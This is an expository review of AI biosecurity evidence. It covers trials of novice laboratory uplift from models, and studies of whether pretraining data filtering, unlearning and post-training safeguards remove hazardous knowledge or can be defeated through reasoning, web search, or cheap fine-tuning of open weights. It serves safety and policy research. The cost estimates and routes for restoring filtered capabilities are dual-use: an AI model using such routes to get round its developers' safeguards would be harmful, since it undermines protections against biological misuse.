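Only four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without access. The result surprised many experts. One of the trial's senior authors notes, in a commentary published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants with access to models could use o3 throughout the trial.

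### Why four successes against five settles little

So few people succeeded that two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

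Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. When so few people succeed, a trial of this size has little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. If models doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, or nine or ten people out of 77. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial would detect a benefit of that size only about 36% of the time. If models tripled the odds, the trial would detect the benefit about 73% of the time.

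To get more from the data, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) If 20% of novices succeed at such a task without an AI model, the estimate implies that 28% would succeed with one, with an interval from 15% to 52%.

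The interval includes 1, so the effect could be zero or even negative. It also includes benefits large enough to matter to a student or to someone with bad intentions. The statistical model gives an 86% probability that the effect is positive. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and five tasks are a small basis for predicting results on other tasks.

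Partial progress gives somewhat stronger evidence of a benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. These results depend on one another, because nobody can complete a late step without completing the earlier ones. When Hong and colleagues analysed how far people got in each task, the probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96%. People who got further didn't necessarily complete the task, though the progress is useful to someone who has time to keep trying.

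Even a precise result would apply only to the trial's conditions. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, so the trial didn't test whether a novice could set up the work alone. It also left out trained scientists, who Hong and colleagues suggest may benefit more because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Both groups worked with finished products, so any benefit could come from the models' knowledge as easily as from their reasoning.

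### Learning a skill that nobody has written down

In the trial, models gave the clearest advantage in cell culture, which takes manual skill as well as planning. Experts had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Participants with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but the smaller difference across all participants was not.

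Cloning was the only task in which the group with models did slightly worse, even though it depends more on working out a correct plan, which might seem to suit a language model. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes in cloning, where they had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, so an incorrect plan can hinder the work as much as poor manual skill.

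Demonstrations still seem to teach some things better than text does. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Many participants with models made little use of what the models could do. For example, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph can show a problem that a novice doesn't know how to describe.

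*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The paper distinguishes gaining knowledge from "real uplift", which means that an untrained person becomes able to perform a complex task competently. The researchers gave a routine biology task to ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1.

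On the first attempt, three of the five participants with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without it had succeeded. If o1 made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

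Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching people work. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The problem seemed to disappear after a switch to o1 and its research mode, but o1's long answers slowed people down. A model may have information about a type of machine but not about the particular one in front of the user, and more training on mathematics would not supply the missing details.

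Robots might eventually remove the need for manual skill. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. The paper ranks laboratory ability on four levels, from an apprentice who handles single objects to a scientist. The model carried out several fixed protocols in simulation. Real laboratories also have worn equipment, variable materials, contamination and unexpected failures, and the authors call the remaining gap "substantial".

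### Laboratory evidence on newer models

All the models in the novice trial are now more than a year old. Participants started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. They got access to GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in cloning, and users have had more time to learn how to question them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the strongest models.

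AISI reports more encouraging laboratory results than Active Site, but in much less detail. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The report doesn't give the novices' success rate, the number of participants or any result for a comparison group. Some novices in Active Site's trial succeeded at difficult tasks without a model, so success alone doesn't show that a model helped.

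The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, because people who are more determined, or whose experiments are already going well, may ask more questions. In cell culture, Hong and colleagues found somewhat higher odds of success with heavier use, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no relationship (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73).

AISI has published more about the models' written advice. Human experts scored 44% on its biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, or about 83%. In mid-2025, a model outscored experts for the first time on questions that included photographs of the kinds of problem a novice would face. Novices who send photographs could therefore get help with some of what they can't put into words. But AISI describes knowledge alone as "far from sufficient" to match a PhD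 researcher's support in the laboratory.

No public randomised trial seems to have tested novices using 2026 models at the bench. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relies on the mid-2025 trial for its randomised evidence on laboratory work, and AISI's list of posts in October 2026 contains no follow-up to its own novice studies. Benchmarks from 2026 show that newer models can often give good written advice about experiments, but the only large trial of whether such advice helps novices succeed used models that their developers have since replaced.

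## Could transferred reasoning supply hazardous facts that were filtered out?

The models in Hong and colleagues' novice trial knew a great deal of biology. A model whose developer had filtered hazardous documents out of its pretraining data would know less, but some of that protection would be lost if the model could work out the missing facts for itself. The argument that it could has five premises:

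1. Filtering removes specific hazardous facts but leaves general science.
2. Reasoning skill survives the filter, because it comes from mathematics and code.
3. That skill carries over to biology and chemistry.
4. The missing facts are derivable from what the model still knows.
5. The derivation is accurate enough to use without experiments.

Together, the five premises imply that filtering fails against a model that reasons well. If any one is false, that conclusion doesn't follow, although filtering might still fail for other reasons. The experiments that test these premises use harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge.

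### What a filter removes and what it leaves

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of filtering on language models, reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The stronger of their two filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The weaker filter did the same in that stage, but in the final stage, which used higher-quality text, it passed the flagged documents to a small trained classifier that could restore harmless ones. This cut the share removed in the final stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

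O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio to test what the filtered models had lost. This public test covers biology knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, and the unfiltered model was trained only until it reached 50%. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they scored below the unfiltered model on the remaining multiple-choice questions. Filtering barely changed the models' scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

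Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A history of a city could lose its paragraph about an epidemic and keep the rest. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered data and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data.

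The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For a model trained on data with whole documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, and the correctness of its free-text answers to common health questions fell roughly tenfold or more. It lost a little ability in biology and no measurable ability in other sciences or the humanities.

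So a filter can remove a subject and leave most related subjects intact. But hazardous biology may be harder than medicine to separate from ordinary biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, and proposes marking hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that accurate labels are hard to obtain for an entire pretraining set. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter setting compensated for an inaccurate classifier but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

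Even a little hazardous text that slips past a filter can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through them. But a model that learned a hazardous fact from such a leak would be remembering it, so leaks count against filters without supporting the claim about reasoning. A filter that removes too much weakens that claim, because it also removes the general science a model would need to derive the facts. The first premise therefore best fits a narrow, accurate filter, which is the hardest kind to build.

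### Does reasoning survive the filter?

None of the filtered models in these two projects was a reasoning model. O'Brien and colleagues skipped even the instruction tuning that teaches a model to converse, and common-sense tests are weak evidence about long chains of reasoning. The evidence that reasoning survives filtering is therefore mostly indirect. Filters for biology leave mathematics and code in place, and developers apply RLVR afterwards, on problems the filter does not affect.

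In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They could still find the answer in an unfamiliar passage, so the filter had removed knowledge without removing the ability to use it when it was supplied.

A possible objection is that some reasoning is specific to a subject. A virologist learns to diagnose problems partly by reading other virologists, and a filter removes those texts too. The drug-discovery agents that improved once they had an expert's method illustrate how much such habits matter. Filtering might therefore leave general reasoning intact but remove the best strategies for the missing subject. No experiment on filtered models has separated general reasoning from these subject-specific strategies.

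### Transfer to a subject the model never studied

Training on mathematics and code has carried over to science unevenly. The models tested had all been trained on ordinary scientific text, and part of the apparent transfer came from recalling facts they had learned but failed to use. A model trained on filtered data has fewer such facts to recall, so the gains measured on models trained on unfiltered data probably overstate how much the same training would improve it on the filtered subject.

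Skill in calculation and experimental logic doesn't give a model facts that it has to learn from another source. The skills themselves do seem to apply widely, so a model that has learned to interpret a control experiment or balance a reaction could do so for any organism or compound. A defender of the argument can also point out that a narrow filter leaves most of biology untouched.

### Facts that no document states

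Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model could learn a censored fact from hints spread across its training data. They gave five cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each one, giving its distance or direction from known cities. No statement named the hidden city. Without writing out any reasoning, the model then gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also identify a hidden city's country and choose a typical food.

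This was possible because the hidden fact followed from the training data. A distance from Sydney places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city leaves at most two points, where the circles cross, and a distance from a third usually rules one out. Treutlein and colleagues had added some noise to the distances, but thousands of examples still pointed to the hidden city.

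Other models worked out a coin's bias from individual tosses, or a function's rule from input-output pairs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability grows with model size. But performance was unreliable, especially for more complicated rules, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make the much harder inferences that would matter for safety.

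In later work, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain behaviour that they see only later. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) tested whether models could combine facts from training into knowledge that the training data didn't contain, and found that their ability to do this was limited.

Huang, Zhu and Guo (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that models draw such inferences by associating concepts that occur together, whether or not one causes the other, and that this explains both the successes and the failures. Suppose that everyone from a certain town in the training data speaks Welsh and also happens to play chess. A model told that Anna comes from the town may infer that she speaks Welsh, which is reasonable, and that she plays chess, which is a hallucination.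 Experiments on five language models fitted this account. A model could therefore give a confident answer about a missing laboratory fact whether or not the remaining evidence settles the matter.

Models trained on filtered data provide a more direct test. Rathi and Radford's largest model retained most of its biology knowledge but scored near chance on medical exams, so it did not infer whatever medicine follows from biology. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened with model size. It should have narrowed if larger models were inferring the missing medicine from what they had learned. However, these models were small and had no reasoning training, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models.

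Protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from words, show partial transfer. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. Scaling up from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the unfiltered model's rank correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one.

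So roughly a third of the gain came from patterns that viral proteins share with other proteins. At the two largest model sizes, filtering hurt predictions of a protein's stability less than predictions of its biological fitness. Stability depends heavily on physics that applies to every protein, which may be why data on other proteins were more useful for predicting it. The estimate is rough because one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and because a protein model extends patterns without reasoning in words. Still, the results fit the distinction between facts that general principles largely determine and facts that someone has to measure.

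### Rediscovering forgotten algorithms

Computer science is the most favourable field for deriving missing knowledge, because algorithms follow from logic and a program can check them. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed removing a known result from a model, along with everything that leads directly to it, and then asking the model to derive it again from basic principles. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 20 textbook algorithms in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*

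Zhao and colleagues used unlearning, which trains an existing model to stop producing chosen knowledge and takes much less compute than pretraining a new model without it. They then gave each model programming problems that required the unlearned algorithm. The model could run code, submit a solution and receive criticism of its failures. They ran 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help.

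| Model | Success, no hint (%) | Success, general hint (%) | Success, step-by-step hint (%) | Algorithms recovered without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 | 10 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 | 11 of 20 |

There were nine algorithms that no model recovered without a hint. The models did much better on simple ideas than on surprising ones. At least once, they recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with a low difficulty rating on a Chinese programming site, but they recovered none of the six with higher ratings. Qwen3-4B-Thinking rediscovered Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network in 55.5% of its attempts. No model rediscovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which saves work through a combination of sums that there is no obvious reason to try.

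The two Qwen models provide the closest comparison of how well models recover missing knowledge with and without reasoning training. They are the same size and from the same family, and the one trained to reason at length recovered four more algorithms and succeeded far more often. This gives the argument some support, but the reasoning model may simply be the better programmer, and it still failed on half the algorithms.

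Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for filtering. Some knowledge of the algorithms probably remained, so some apparent rediscovery may have been partly recall, and Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as a rough upper limit. But unlearning also rewarded the models for not revealing the algorithm, and a lasting effect of that training could have caused some failures. The researchers tried to avoid this by leaving the programming problems out of the unlearning data. The recovery with step-by-step hints suggests that the models could still write the code once given the idea.

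In a related test, Zhao and colleagues prevented models from writing the algorithm's name but left their knowledge intact. Success rates dropped by 19% to 39%. Much apparent reasoning may therefore depend on recognising a familiar problem, and a filter removes that familiarity.

Laboratory facts are harder to derive than algorithms because many of them, such as the number of human chromosomes, don't follow from anything else a model could know, and because the model has no program to check its answers. In the Science Prediction Universe, even the best agent put about three in ten pairs of experiments in the wrong order. A model might therefore be able to derive some filtered facts but not others. Nobody has published a count of how many hazardous facts are in each group, and publishing one would itself be dangerous.

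### Many uncertain steps

A derivation that would be useful in practice usually has several parts, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If each of ten steps is right with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, all ten are right with probability:

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If a model is 90% accurate on each step and its errors are independent, it has about a 12% chance of getting twenty steps right. To have an even chance, it would need to be about 96.6% accurate on each step.

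This calculation can be too pessimistic. Errors are rarely independent, and if a model that gets one step right is more likely to get the others right, its chance of getting every step right is higher than the product. Some steps tolerate a small error or have more than one acceptable answer. Others, such as arithmetic, can be checked on a computer, which brings their accuracy close to 1.

The remaining steps are a problem because correcting a doubtful measured fact takes an experiment, and the fifth premise is that no experiment is needed. Producing many derivations doesn't avoid this, since someone who can't test them can't tell which is right. In the prediction benchmarks, neither a model's own confidence nor agreement between models reliably showed which predictions were correct.

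The objection is weaker for someone who has a laboratory and patience. A derivation then only has to narrow the choices to a number worth testing, and a ranking that is right more often than chance can do that. But this would mean only that reasoning saves a skilled person some experiments, which is a weaker claim than that it gets around the filter. The person also needs practical skill, which the novice trial showed to be scarce.

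Rathi and Radford point out that long derivations would also make misuse easier to detect, because a filtered model's reasoning would give a monitoring system much more text on the forbidden subject than a recalled answer would. This helps only when the developer runs the model and can monitor its output.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which describe its models' abilities and risks, distinguish help with known chemical and biological weapons (the CB-1 threshold) from help with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

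Both thresholds concern how much a model would help someone, whether the help comes from memory, documents or reasoning, so they don't show whether a model can derive hazardous knowledge or only recall it. A model could reach CB-1 without deriving anything, because information about known weapons already exists.

Help with something novel seems closer to derivation, since nobody has written the answer down. But rediscovering a known fact from the surrounding science may be easier than inventing something new, so a model below CB-2 might still be able to do it. A model could also reach CB-2 by combining hazardous facts it had memorized, which a model trained on filtered data could not do. Using these thresholds to study derivation would require results for the same model trained with and without those facts.

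### Routes that need no derivation

A model can get a missing fact in simpler ways than by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, and an assistant with web search can find such documents itself. For ordinary subjects, looking a fact up is the normal remedy. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) trains small reasoning models to recognise a gap in their knowledge and ask a second model a short question about it, with a penalty that discourages needless questions. The paper's premise is that more thinking won't produce a fact the model doesn't have.

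Search weakens a filter only for information that can be found. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would contribute less. The model could still explain what it found. They showed that a safeguard applied after training made models much worse at using hazardous passages, and they recommend combining it with filtering, although neither was sufficient against every attack they tried.

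When a model's weights are public, developers also worry that further training could restore what was filtered out. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. But Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of overcoming that resistance at less than $100, and at about $80 for their largest protein model. Both figures assume that suitable training data are available, and O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining them may be a major obstacle. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining gives more protection than leaving it out. In a test with medicine and a model of 1 billion parameters, suppression raised the amount of further training needed to restore the subject more than twentyfold.

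A developer that hosts its own model has more control and could offer the public a filtered version while giving trusted researchers a complete one, as Rathi and Radford suggest. With filtering alone, the developer would have to pretrain a separate model for each level of access. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to get several versions from one training run. All these measures focus on limiting access to facts, which seems the right priority while looking up a fact remains much easier than deriving it.

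### Reasoning training on a filtered model

The direct test of the argument would be to give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same reasoning training in mathematics and code, then evaluate both on the removed subject. No published experiment seems to have done this. Some commercial reasoning models may have been pretrained on filtered data, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' statements in 2025 and found that no developer explained precisely what it had removed or how it had checked the result.

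The closest cases are models whose training text was filtered by date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes several. The largest it discusses in detail is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Asking a modern model to pretend that it lives in the past doesn't work as well, because later knowledge still affects its answers. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, one question behind Talkie is whether a model like it could anticipate later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an especially demanding test, in which a model that knows nothing after 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

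*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained mainly on text from before 1900, then rewarded through reinforcement learning for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as radioactive decay. Its developers report a physics score of 0.58, and a later version did better.

This is weak evidence for the argument. The reinforcement learning used physics puzzles, so any improvement in physics is in-domain learning, not transfer from mathematics. The puzzles also included the crucial observations, which a laboratory would have to supply. Finally, the filter let some text from after 1900 into the standard base model's training data, which is why the same project produced a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.
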